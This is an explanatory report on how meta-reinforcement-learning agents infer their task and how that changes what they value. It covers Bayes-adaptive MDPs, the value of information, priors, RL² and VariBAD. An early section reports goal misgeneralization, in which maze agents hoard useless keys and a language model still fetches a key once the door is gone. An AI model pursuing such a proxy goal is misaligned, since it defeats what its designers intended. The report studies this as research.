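# How meta-reinforcement-learning agents infer their task and adjust what they value

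## What an agent values, and what it means for value to depend on context

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent on many tasks so that it can learn each new one quickly. The agent is a neural network that acts in a game, a simulation or a robot body. It usually isn't told which task it faces, so it has to infer the task from its observations, the effects of its actions and the rewards it receives, which researchers call task inference. The inferred task can change how much the agent values something. For example, an object that was worth a long detour in one task may be useless in the next. Value gating is a convenient name for this dependence of value on the inferred task, though most papers on such agents do not use the term.

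### Reward, return and value in a room with a key

Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with a single task. For example, an agent on a small grid might need a key to unlock a door and reach the prize behind it. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which consists of the square it occupies and whether it holds the key. It then takes an *action*, a move to a neighbouring square. Reaching the prize gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. The *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's action in each state. The *return* is the total reward of a run, with later rewards counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state onward. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process, the standard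 formal model of a task. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to raise the average return.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the key is two moves from the start, and the prize is three moves from the key. An agent that fetches the key and goes straight through the door collects its reward on the fifth move, so the start is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Picking up the key gives no reward, but once the agent has it, the prize is three moves away and the state is worth 0.9², or 0.81. In a room with no key, the same square would be worth zero.

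If there is no door and the prize is also three moves from the start, the square where the key lies is worth 0.81 with or without the key. The detour to fetch the key then cuts the return from 0.81 to 0.66.

Philosophers distinguish terminal value from instrumental value. Terminal value, also called intrinsic value, is the value a thing has "for its own sake" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*). Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else. In an example from the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a shopper pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to carry the keys. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) apply the distinction to reinforcement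 learning, where the reward function expresses terminal goals and the value function also assigns value to means.

That mapping is clear when the reward function is written down. It is harder to say what a trained network values, because the network holds no copy of the reward function, only weights that past rewards have shaped. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes work on human decision-making that places values in both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. For an artificial agent, "values" can safely mean only what its choices favour, along with any value estimates it computes.

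Those estimates can go wrong when more than one rule fits the agent's training. If every training room had a locked door, "fetch keys" and "fetch keys when a door needs one" would fit the agent's experience equally well, and nothing would force the network towards the longer rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes of keys and chests, where each chest used up one key and only opening a chest gave a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. This is called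 goal misgeneralization: an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

The problem would have been very hard to detect in the training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar environment to compare the true goal with a proxy that also rewards keys. Both goals lead to nearly the same behaviour when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but the proxy leads to long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

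A language model showed a milder version of this behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B a full text map of a grid and explained what keys and doors do. With a locked door in the way, the model reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The key's value to the model therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on the door. The researchers had not trained the model on these grids, so the habit must come from its general training, which makes it harder to explain than the maze agent's.

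The harm from treating a means as an end depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues study a loop of three states: a common state that gives no reward and takes a long time to leave, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a terminal state that gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the start. They then replace the true reward with a blend, (1 − β) × reward + β × value. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, staying in the instrumental state forever is optimal under the blend if M is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave. The true average reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible. The theorem is about a reward function that misstates a person's goals. It applies to a trained agent only to the extent that the agent's own valuations mix reward and value in the same way.

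### Many tasks and a memory

In the rooms above, the agent can see whether there is a door, so a value function over visible states could in principle get every case right. The problem is harder when two tasks look identical. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example. The environment contains a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and the agent picks 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. When both settings are equally common, a policy that responds only to the visible state averages a total reward of 5 over ten tries. An agent that remembers its choice and reward from the first try can choose correctly from then on, and averages 9.5.

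Memory usually takes one of two forms. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers that it updates with each observation. A transformer keeps a window of past steps and draws on all of them to compute the next action. In both, the weights stay fixed while the agent is in use, and only the activations, the numbers passing through the network, change with experience. Researchers call this in-context learning. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as π(action | state, context), where the context may simply be the history so far. They contrast such agents with goal-conditioned ones, which receive the task explicitly. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, add that the context must contain evidence the model can use to adapt its later decisions to the task, so merely responding to a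 prompt does not qualify.

Training such an agent involves two nested processes, which *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls the outer loop and the inner loop. The outer loop draws a task from the task distribution, which is the set of training tasks and how often each comes up. It lets the agent act on that task for several runs with its memory intact, adjusts the weights to raise the return over all those runs, and then draws another task. The inner loop is the agent's adaptation within one task. In a memory-based agent, the network does this by itself, helped by inputs that include its previous action and the reward that followed. Training favours bolder exploration if the first few runs do not count towards the return than if every step counts.

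Beck and colleagues illustrate the aim of meta-reinforcement learning with a robot chef. Each kitchen stores its pots and spices in different places, and learning every kitchen from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. By training in many kitchens, the robot can instead learn how to find its way around an unfamiliar one.

In this report, a *trial* is one run from reset to end, and an *episode* is a series of trials on one task, with the agent keeping its memory between trials. Some papers reverse these terms. For Beck and colleagues, a trial contains several episodes.

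### Three ways for value to depend on the situation

Value gating means that how much an agent values an outcome or action depends on the information about its task in its observations and memory. This does not imply that the agent makes a conscious judgement. Three quite different arrangements fit the definition.

One way value can depend on context is through *inferred reward*. An agent is in a room with a red box and a blue box, each with its own key. The reward is in the red box in half the tasks and in the blue box in the other half, and the agent isn't told which. When it opens the red box and finds nothing, it can infer that the reward is in the blue box, so the blue key becomes worth fetching. The agent now values a different outcome, but a single aim, collecting reward, explains both choices.

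With *inferred mechanics*, the agent has its goal from the start, perhaps as an input that specifies the blue box, but it doesn't know how the world works, such as which key fits which lock. Finding out changes only instrumental value. The useful key gains value and the other loses it, while the value of an open blue box stays the same. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world called XLand, mostly faces problems of this kind. Run and Ding similarly distinguish changes in the reward rule, after which an agent must reinterpret its feedback, from changes in the world's dynamics, which alter its evidence about what each action leads to.

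An agent has a *switching aim* if the context determines its terminal aim, even if it is certain about the rewards and mechanics. For example, it pursues keys on green floors and boxes on grey floors, each for its own sake.

Behaviour alone often cannot show whether an agent's aim changes with context or whether the agent has one aim and infers different rewards or mechanics. Suppose an agent fetches keys on green floors and ignores them on grey ones. It may have learned that green rooms have locked doors, or that keys themselves earn reward there, or it may just pursue keys wherever the floor is green. If green floors and locked doors always went together in training, all three can produce the same behaviour. Removing the door does not fully settle the question, because an agent that keeps fetching keys could have an aim that switches with floor colour, or it could have one constant aim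 and be slow to register that the door has gone.

Part of this ambiguity can be stated exactly. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key, and 0 before that and after the run ends. In the room above, this adds 0.9 to the reward for picking up the key, subtracts 0.1 for each further move with it, and subtracts 1 on the final move. Discounted to the start, these amounts sum to zero. The best behaviour is therefore the same under both reward functions, even though only one rewards picking up the key.

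The two can diverge when the world changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a reward defined over states and actions may depend on the old dynamics, because it credits an action for where that action used to lead. In one experiment, the researchers inferred rewards from demonstrations in a maze and then moved the wall. A new policy trained on rewards over states and actions headed along the old route, which was now blocked. A policy trained on a reward over states alone, inferred with the paper's method, reached the goal.

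Beliefs are no easier to infer from behaviour than aims. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned the effects of two treatments perfectly. They construct two internal models that match every observation but favour opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Observers therefore can't predict from the AI's behaviour which treatment it would choose for these patients, even though they know what it is maximizing. Decision theorists face a related problem when they know neither an agent's beliefs nor its aims. Suppose one agent gives a task a probability of a half, while a second agent gives it a quarter but cares twice as much about the outcome. The two can make identical choices if the second agent cares correspondingly less about outcomes in the remaining tasks. Tests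 in more varied conditions narrow the possibilities, and Arghal and colleagues argue for examining a network's internal representations as well.

Experiments can still address two questions without settling what the agent ultimately wants. The first is whether training on diverse tasks produces value gating at all. *Keys and Chests* shows that varied mazes are not enough when keys are scarce in all of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by contrast, an agent whose training included stretches without monsters largely stopped hoarding shields once the monsters had gone. The second question is where the inference fails. Moeini and colleagues report one hypothesis that early meta-RL agents identify the training tasks most similar to the new one and act as if they were facing one of those. Such an agent would do well on familiar tasks but apply another task's valuations to an unfamiliar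 one.

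## How a belief about the task changes what an action is worth

In theory, we can calculate exactly how far an agent should revise its valuations as it gathers evidence about its task. A small example shows most of how this works. An agent can press a red button or a blue one, and it faces one of two tasks that look identical. In task A, red pays +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. In task B, red pays −1 with probability 0.8 and +1 otherwise. Blue has the opposite odds to red in each task, so it usually loses in A and wins in B.

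The agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each task. With two tasks, it can be written as a single number b, the probability of task A. Pressing red gives an average reward of 0.6 in A and −0.6 in B, so it is worth 0.6b − 0.6(1 − b), or 0.6(2b − 1). Blue is worth the same amount with the opposite sign. If the two tasks are equally common, b starts at 0.5 and both colours are worth zero.

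Each outcome changes b through Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each task by how likely that task was to produce the outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A win on red is four times as likely in A as in B, so it multiplies the odds of A by four. One win raises b from 0.5 to 0.8 and the worth of red from 0 to 0.36. A second win raises b to 0.94 and the worth of red to 0.53. The worth of red rises only because the agent has more information about its task, since the button's payoffs stay the same.

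A loss on blue is exactly as strong a sign of task A as a win on red, so after twenty presses the agent needs to remember only how many outcomes favoured each task, not their order. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) show more generally that when the agent can see its physical state and only the task is hidden, the best policy needs nothing from the past except the current belief. They also show that, for a given history, the belief does not depend on the policy that produced it, so an agent learns as much from pressing red by accident as from pressing it on purpose.

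### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The buttons are always in the same place, so only the belief changes, but in most problems the agent's physical state changes too. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (MDP) handles both by treating the physical state s and the belief b as a single state, the pair (s, b). Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the idea to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who described it in 1959 and called the pair a "hyperstate". The current name appears in the subtitle of Duff's dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002).

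Let w stand for a task and b(w) for the probability the agent gives it. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Its new belief b′ is

b′(w) ∝ b(w) × P(r, s′ | s, a, w),

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to be rescaled. Before it acts, the agent can also work out what to expect by averaging over the tasks it considers possible:

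R⁺(s, b, a) = Σ_w b(w) R(s, a, w)

P⁺(r, s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_w b(w) P(r, s′ | s, a, w)

The first line gives the expected reward, which for the red button reduces to 0.6(2b − 1). The second gives the probability of each outcome. When the agent is uncertain about mechanics but not about rewards, its belief affects an action's value through this second line. In the previous section's room with the key, holding the right key was worth 0.81. If the agent thinks the key fits the only door with probability b, and a key that doesn't fit leads nowhere, holding it is worth 0.81b.

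The Bellman equation then defines the value of each pair as the best action's expected reward plus the discounted value of the pair that follows:

V(s, b) = max_a [ R⁺(s, b, a) + γ Σ_{r, s′} P⁺(r, s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Because the updated belief b′ appears on the right-hand side of the equation, an action's value includes the value of what the agent learns from its result. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simpler form for problems where the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only how its actions change the state. The sum is then only over next states, because the agent learns nothing new from the reward.

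Researchers call a policy that solves this equation *Bayes-optimal*. It earns the highest average return possible without knowing the task in advance. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore first, so an agent that already knew the task would usually do better, especially early on. With the two buttons, an agent that knows the task can expect 0.6 from its first press, while one that starts from b = 0.5 can expect 0.

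The red-and-blue problem is easy to solve because the whole history reduces to one count. Most problems are much harder. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calculates that a world with |S| physical states, each of which can lead to every other, has |S|ᵗ reachable pairs after t steps. With five states and ten steps, that is nearly ten million. Bellman called this the problem of the expanding grid. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) adds that the designer often doesn't know how to write down the set of possible tasks, and that even updating the belief can take too much computation.

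Some planning methods approximate the exact solution by sampling. Guez, Silver and Dayan describe one such planner in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). It repeatedly draws one task from the current belief, simulates a future as if that task were the true one, and records the return in a tree of possible futures. They prove that the averages in the tree converge on the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows. On a benchmark called Grid10, their planner collected an average total reward of 32.7, against 21.8 for the next best method. Meta-RL networks instead approximate the solution by training on many sampled tasks.

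Posterior sampling takes less computation than Bayes-optimal behaviour, but it explores less efficiently because the agent ignores its own uncertainty. The agent draws one task from its belief, acts for a whole trial as though it were certain of that task, and then draws again. Zintgraf and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent systematically searches the cells that could contain the goal, and takes the best route from the second trial onwards. The posterior-sampling agent heads for one guessed cell at a time, often crosses cells it has already ruled out, and needs six trials to do as well.

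### What it is worth to find out

Suppose there is also a grey button that always gives a reward of 0.1. The agent has b = 0.5, two presses left and no discounting. Pressing grey twice yields 0.20. Red has an expected reward of zero, so an agent that maximises only the next reward will choose grey. But if the agent presses red and wins, b rises to 0.8 and red is worth 0.36 on the second press. If it loses, b falls to 0.2 and blue is worth 0.36. Trying red and then choosing the better colour therefore has an expected total of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for pressing grey twice.

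The advantage depends on having time to use the information. With one press left, grey is the better choice because the agent has no later press in which to use what red would reveal. With three presses left, starting with red yields 0.75, compared with 0.30 for pressing grey every time. Discounting later rewards also reduces the advantage. With two presses left, red is the better start only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.38.

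Decision theorists call this benefit the *value of information*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits the concept to a 1966 paper by Howard. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define it as the value of the agent's current situation given everything it has observed, minus the value of the same situation under its initial belief. With one press left, the agent in the example can expect 0.36 if it has tried red and 0.10 if it has learned nothing, so the information is worth 0.26. To get it, the agent gave up a sure 0.10 on the first press. A button that gave no reward but revealed the task would be worth even more, because the agent would then earn 0.60 on its second press.

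By this definition, information has no value if it can't improve a later decision. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of watching television, which adds to what an agent has observed but may not help it earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze helps because it narrows down where the reward could be. They also describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a guaranteed reward of 21. In 10% of cases a nearby bush is a better source of food, but going to look carries a penalty of 5 and means missing meals. If γ is large enough, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes to look, and returns to the weed for good if the bush is empty. If γ is small, it stays on the weed.

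The best action can also be one that currently looks worse than another. Duff and Barto imagine a person who has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants as many heads as possible. Flipping one coin reveals nothing about the other, so the best strategy typically includes some flips of the coin that looks worse. They warn against a common simplification, in which the agent replaces its belief with a best guess at each step and plans as if the guess were true. If a good option looks bad at the start, such an agent may never try it, and so never get the evidence to correct its guess.

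### How the prior limits the change

So far b has started at 0.5. The starting belief, or *prior*, should match how often each task occurs. An ideal meta-RL agent's prior matches how often each task occurred in training. If task B made up 1% of the training tasks, the agent starts with b = 0.99. The table shows what the next press on red is worth after a run of losses on red, for three priors.

| Losses on red | A and B equally common | B in 1% of tasks | B never occurs |
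|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.36 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.27 | 0.60 |

In the 1% case, four successive losses lower b from 0.99 to 0.96, 0.86, 0.61 and then 0.28. An agent that always picks the better-looking colour stays with red through three losses and switches after the fourth. When red and blue are the only options, no policy has a higher expected return, because pressing either colour gives equally strong evidence and the agent gains nothing by testing the one that looks worse. This is one of a family of problems proposed by Feldman, in which the agent knows the two payoff patterns but not which option has which. *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (2022) establishes exactly when picking the better-looking option is the best strategy for these problems.

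Staying with red after three losses is reasonable because the agent is still more likely to be in task A than in task B. Of 100,000 tasks drawn from this distribution, 99,000 are task A, and 792 of those would begin with three losses on red. Only 1,000 are task B, and 512 of those would begin the same way. Each win on red cancels a loss, so the agent switches only when losses outnumber wins by four. When the task is B, that takes between six and seven presses on average, and by then the agent has a total reward of −4.

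Making B even rarer delays the switch only a little. The agent needs five more losses than wins before it switches if B is one task in a thousand, and ten more if B is one in a million. The delay is short because every press is strong evidence about the task. The prior can matter much more in a less favourable problem. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports a result by Liu and Li on posterior sampling with two options and two possible models. In the worst case, the agent's total shortfall grows in proportion to √(T/p), where T is the number of choices and p is the small prior probability of the true model, so making the true model a hundred times rarer multiplies the worst-case shortfall by ten.

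A prior of exactly zero never changes, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood of the evidence, and the result is always zero. If B never occurred in training, b stays at 1 and the value of red stays at 0.60 however often it loses. A run of ten losses on red happens about once in ten million attempts in task A and about once in nine in task B, but the agent has to treat the run as bad luck because it has no other explanation. Many proofs that Bayesian agents learn successfully therefore assume that the prior gives the true model a positive probability, a condition known as a "grain of truth".

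An agent can fail to adapt if its preferred action provides no evidence about the task, even if its prior gives the true task a positive probability. Suppose the only buttons are red and grey, task A has a prior probability of 1%, and γ is 0.9. The first press on red would be worth −0.59, which is 0.69 less than grey. Even if that press revealed the task with certainty, the agent would gain only 0.5 on each later press, and only if the task is A. That expected gain totals 0.045 after discounting, so a Bayes-optimal agent presses grey forever and its belief never changes. If the task is A, it earns 0.1 per press instead of 0.6.

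Theorists have found much more extreme versions of this trap. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power. With what the paper calls a dogmatic prior, AIXI may never take an exploratory action, and it can stay with any option that has a non-zero expected reward. The prior makes any departure from a chosen policy look disastrous, so the agent never tries one and never finds out otherwise.

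Exploration can also end under a less contrived prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a case where the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life, but eventually the chance of a discovery is too small to justify the reward it would give up. However, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the Bayes-optimal policy does eventually perform as well as possible if the agent can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent, and looks further and further ahead as time passes. How far ahead the agent looks also matters in the button example, where testing red can't be worthwhile if γ is below 0.99.

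### A constant aim with changing valuations

An agent that keeps pressing red through ten losses can have the same aim as one that switches to blue after one loss. They may both be choosing whatever gives the highest expected return and differ only in their priors, so the first agent's persistence doesn't show that it values pressing red for its own sake. In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the reward in each task, R(s, a, w), is fixed, and a reward of +1 counts as +1 at every belief. The function V(s, b) is also fixed. New evidence changes the agent's belief b, which changes the value it derives for each action.

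Because the expected reward R⁺(s, b, a) depends on b, the agent could also be described as having two aims, pressing red in task A and pressing blue in task B, weighted by its belief. Both descriptions predict the same choice for a single press, but they can differ when the agent has a chance to learn which task it faces. With two presses left, the Bayes-optimal agent would use one on a button that gave no reward but revealed the task, because it could then earn 0.60 on the other. An agent with a switching aim would want to press red for its own sake whenever it thought task A more likely. By that aim, pressing the revealing button wastes a chance to press red, and learning the task might lead the agent to press blue next.

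An agent that gives up some reward to get information may still want that information partly for its own sake. As the previous section described, Ng and colleagues showed that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policy unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the same holds when Φ depends on the agent's whole history and not just its physical state. Φ could then measure how certain the agent is about its task, so that the agent is rewarded for becoming more certain but its best policy stays the same. A trained network may not have a constant aim of either kind, since training may produce something quite different from a Bayes-optimal agent.

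## How a network learns to infer the task

Two groups showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce close to Bayes-optimal behaviour if the network has a memory and trains on many tasks. Designers don't have to write down a belief or a rule for updating it. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, treat learning a reinforcement-learning algorithm as itself a reinforcement-learning problem, hence the name "RL-squared". Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) describe nearly the same method in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* treats RL² as the first landmark in the line of memory-based agents that led to AdA.

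### Training on whole episodes

RL² training repeats the following cycle. (Duan and colleagues use the words "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

1. The training program draws a task from the task distribution and clears the network's hidden state, the list of numbers that serves as its memory.
2. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if a trial has just ended and 0 otherwise. It combines these with the hidden state to compute a new hidden state and a probability for each action.
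3. When a trial ends, the environment resets, but the hidden state carries over to the next trial on the same task.
4. After a fixed number of trials the episode ends, and the program discards the hidden state.
5. The program adjusts the weights to raise the total discounted reward over the whole episode, averaged across many tasks.

The reward input is essential. Wang and colleagues removed it from agents trained on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options (arms) with unknown payoffs. Performance fell to chance because the network no longer had evidence about which arm was better.

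Training rewards early exploration because the return covers the whole episode. In the previous section's button example, training would favour the safe grey button if each episode lasted one press, but would favour trying red first if it lasted two. The designer doesn't need to add a bonus for exploring. However, trying red first increases the return only if the network then uses the result, so the network has to learn both behaviours together.

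During training, the agent also learns to estimate the return still to come. In Wang and colleagues' agent, one recurrent network produces both this value estimate and the action probabilities. The training algorithm compares the actual return with the estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. Both outputs depend on the hidden state, which depends on the history h of everything since the episode began. They can therefore differ between two moments when the agent sees the same thing.

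Suppose the training data contain 2,000 episodes that begin with a press on red, half from task A, where red usually wins, and half from task B, where it usually loses. About 1,000 of them start with a win, 800 from task A and 200 from task B. In these episodes, pressing red again earns an average of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is the same value that Bayes' rule gave, but here it comes from simply averaging over the training data. In general,

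average return after h = Σ_w b(w) × (average return after h in task w),

where b(w) is the share of episodes with history h that came from task w. With enough data, that share equals the Bayesian belief. A value estimate that fits the data perfectly must therefore change with the evidence about the task, even though the network never sees a task label. A real network gets there only if its hidden state keeps the relevant evidence and training goes far enough.

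### What the first agents learned

Duan and colleagues first trained RL² on bandits in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own hidden probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with the Gittins index, a classical method that scores each arm separately and is Bayes-optimal when the arms are independent and play continues indefinitely with discounting. They also tested Thompson sampling, the bandit version of posterior sampling. The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 new problems.

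| Problem | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did clearly worse than the Gittins index only on the longest problems. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it performed just as well as the index. The network could represent the better strategy, so the limitation was the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train it.

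The pattern was similar in random tasks with ten states and five actions. With ten trials per task, RL² collected an average reward of 156, compared with 150 for the best established method. With a hundred trials, RL² collected 1,914 and the best established method collected 1,974. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does well in short episodes because it learns to stop exploring sooner. Ten trials are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities that define each task.

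A third experiment used mazes that the agent could see only through images. The maze and the target's location stayed the same for two trials, so the best strategy was to search for the target in the first and return directly to it in the second. In new mazes of the same size as the training mazes, the agent took an average of 52 steps to reach the target in the first trial and 39 in the second. It did not improve further over three extra trials, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights, and these figures come from the best training run.

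Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent would give up immediate reward for information. Their bandit had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so 0.2 meant the second arm. On the first pull, the eleventh arm's average reward is only 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any other arm. But an agent that starts there can then collect 5 four times, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the other arms one by one would average 11. The trained agent learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then go straight to the best one.

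Another of their experiments adapted the psychologist Harry Harlow's 1949 study of monkeys. The agent saw two images on a simulated screen and chose one by turning towards it. One image earned a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. The same pair appeared for up to ten trials, with left and right shuffled, before the agent faced a new pair. When tested on images it had never seen in training, the trained agent needed only the outcome of its first choice to pick the rewarded image from the second trial onwards, even if that first choice had been wrong. Not every agent learned to do this. With the more reliable of two network designs, 43% of training runs reached the best possible performance.

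### Networks with an explicit belief

In RL², the hidden state mixes evidence about the task with everything else, and only the reward signal trains the network to keep that evidence. Some later designs use a separate module to infer the task. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such modules usually need their own training objective because they get no learning signal from the policy.

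Researchers usually design the training tasks, so they know which one the agent is in. Humplik and colleagues use this knowledge to train a belief network to predict the task from the agent's history. The policy takes the belief network's internal activity as input. The agent never receives the task information, which is needed only during training.

The belief network learns probabilities because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true task. If 800 of 1,000 identical histories came from task A, the average loss is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 0.8. Because the correct belief does not depend on the policy that produced the history, the network can also learn from data that earlier versions of the agent collected.

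The researchers compared several kinds of information for training the belief network. A description of the task, such as the location of the goal, was the most useful. The task's index number and the action an expert would take also helped, although expert actions led to more overfitting. In all four simulated-robot environments, agents that learned from task descriptions beat agents without this help.

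A harder environment, Numpad, provides an example of such a belief. A rolling robot has to visit tiles on a 3×3 grid in a hidden order, and earns a reward the first time it completes each further part of the sequence. It may need to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier. In one example, the agent had found that the first tile was in the lower left corner and the second was in the middle of the bottom row. Its belief network then predicted that the third would be one of the second tile's neighbours, which is correct because the sequences always move between adjacent tiles. Even after training on more than 600 sequences, though, the agents performed worse on sequences they hadn't seen.

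VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, does not need task labels. It represents the task with a short list of numbers, m, whose meaning emerges in training. An *encoder* reads the history so far, hₜ, and produces a probability distribution q(m | hₜ), which serves as the belief. A *decoder* uses m to predict rewards and changes of state. The policy receives the current state and the belief. Training maximizes

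J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ,

averaged over tasks, where

ELBOₜ = E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | hₜ) ‖ q(m | hₜ₋₁)).

J is the policy's expected return, and λ sets how much the prediction objective counts relative to it. τ is all the states and rewards in the episode. The ELBO ("evidence lower bound") is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the episode, which is too hard to compute directly.

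The first term of the ELBO is high when the decoder, given m drawn from the belief at time t, assigns a high probability to what happened. This term splits into separate predictions of each reward and each state change. Because τ includes the rest of the episode, the belief has to contain information about places the agent has not yet visited. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step. Subtracting it discourages changes that do not improve the predictions. The first belief is a standard bell curve for each number in m. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the encoder only on the prediction objective, so they do not need λ to balance the two objectives.

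In a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, the decoder's predictions show how the agent's belief changes. The predicted chance of a reward falls to zero in each cell the agent has searched, and the belief narrows sharply when the agent finds the goal. Of the methods compared in simulated locomotion tasks, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first trial. RL² earned less reward than VariBAD when the task was to work out which way a simulated cheetah should run, and its training was slower and less stable.

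Humplik and colleagues' method needs a useful label for every training task, which is easy to provide in a simulator but may be hard elsewhere. VariBAD needs only the agent's experience, but its objective also rewards predicting details of the environment that don't affect what the agent should do.

### How closely trained networks match Bayesian agents

Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that agents like RL² should become Bayesian because of how they are trained. As *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the argument, the return averaged over sampled tasks estimates exactly what a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes, so an agent that maximizes it fully must be Bayes-optimal. Ortega and colleagues also made the stronger claim that the network's memory tracks the quantities needed for Bayesian updating. For a bandit with independent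 arms that either give a reward or don't, these are the numbers of wins and losses on each arm.

Mikulik and colleagues tested both claims on fourteen kinds of task simple enough to solve exactly. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as coin flips. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers compared the networks with the exact, Bayes-optimal solutions, using the predicted probabilities in the prediction tasks and the rewards earned in the bandits. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal solutions, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

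To compare the internal states, the researchers trained a second network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other. They measured how accurate the translation was and whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating the trained network's states into Bayesian ones worked well, but the reverse did not always work, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. For example, the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter, but the trained network may be in different states.

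The experiment also shows why extracting a belief from a network's activity is weak evidence that the network uses it. In the bandit tasks, the states of even untrained networks translated well into Bayesian ones. A large random network tends to give every history its own pattern of activity, so a flexible enough translator can recover the counts from that pattern. Mikulik and colleagues add that their conclusions hold only when the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it, which may not happen in more complex tasks.

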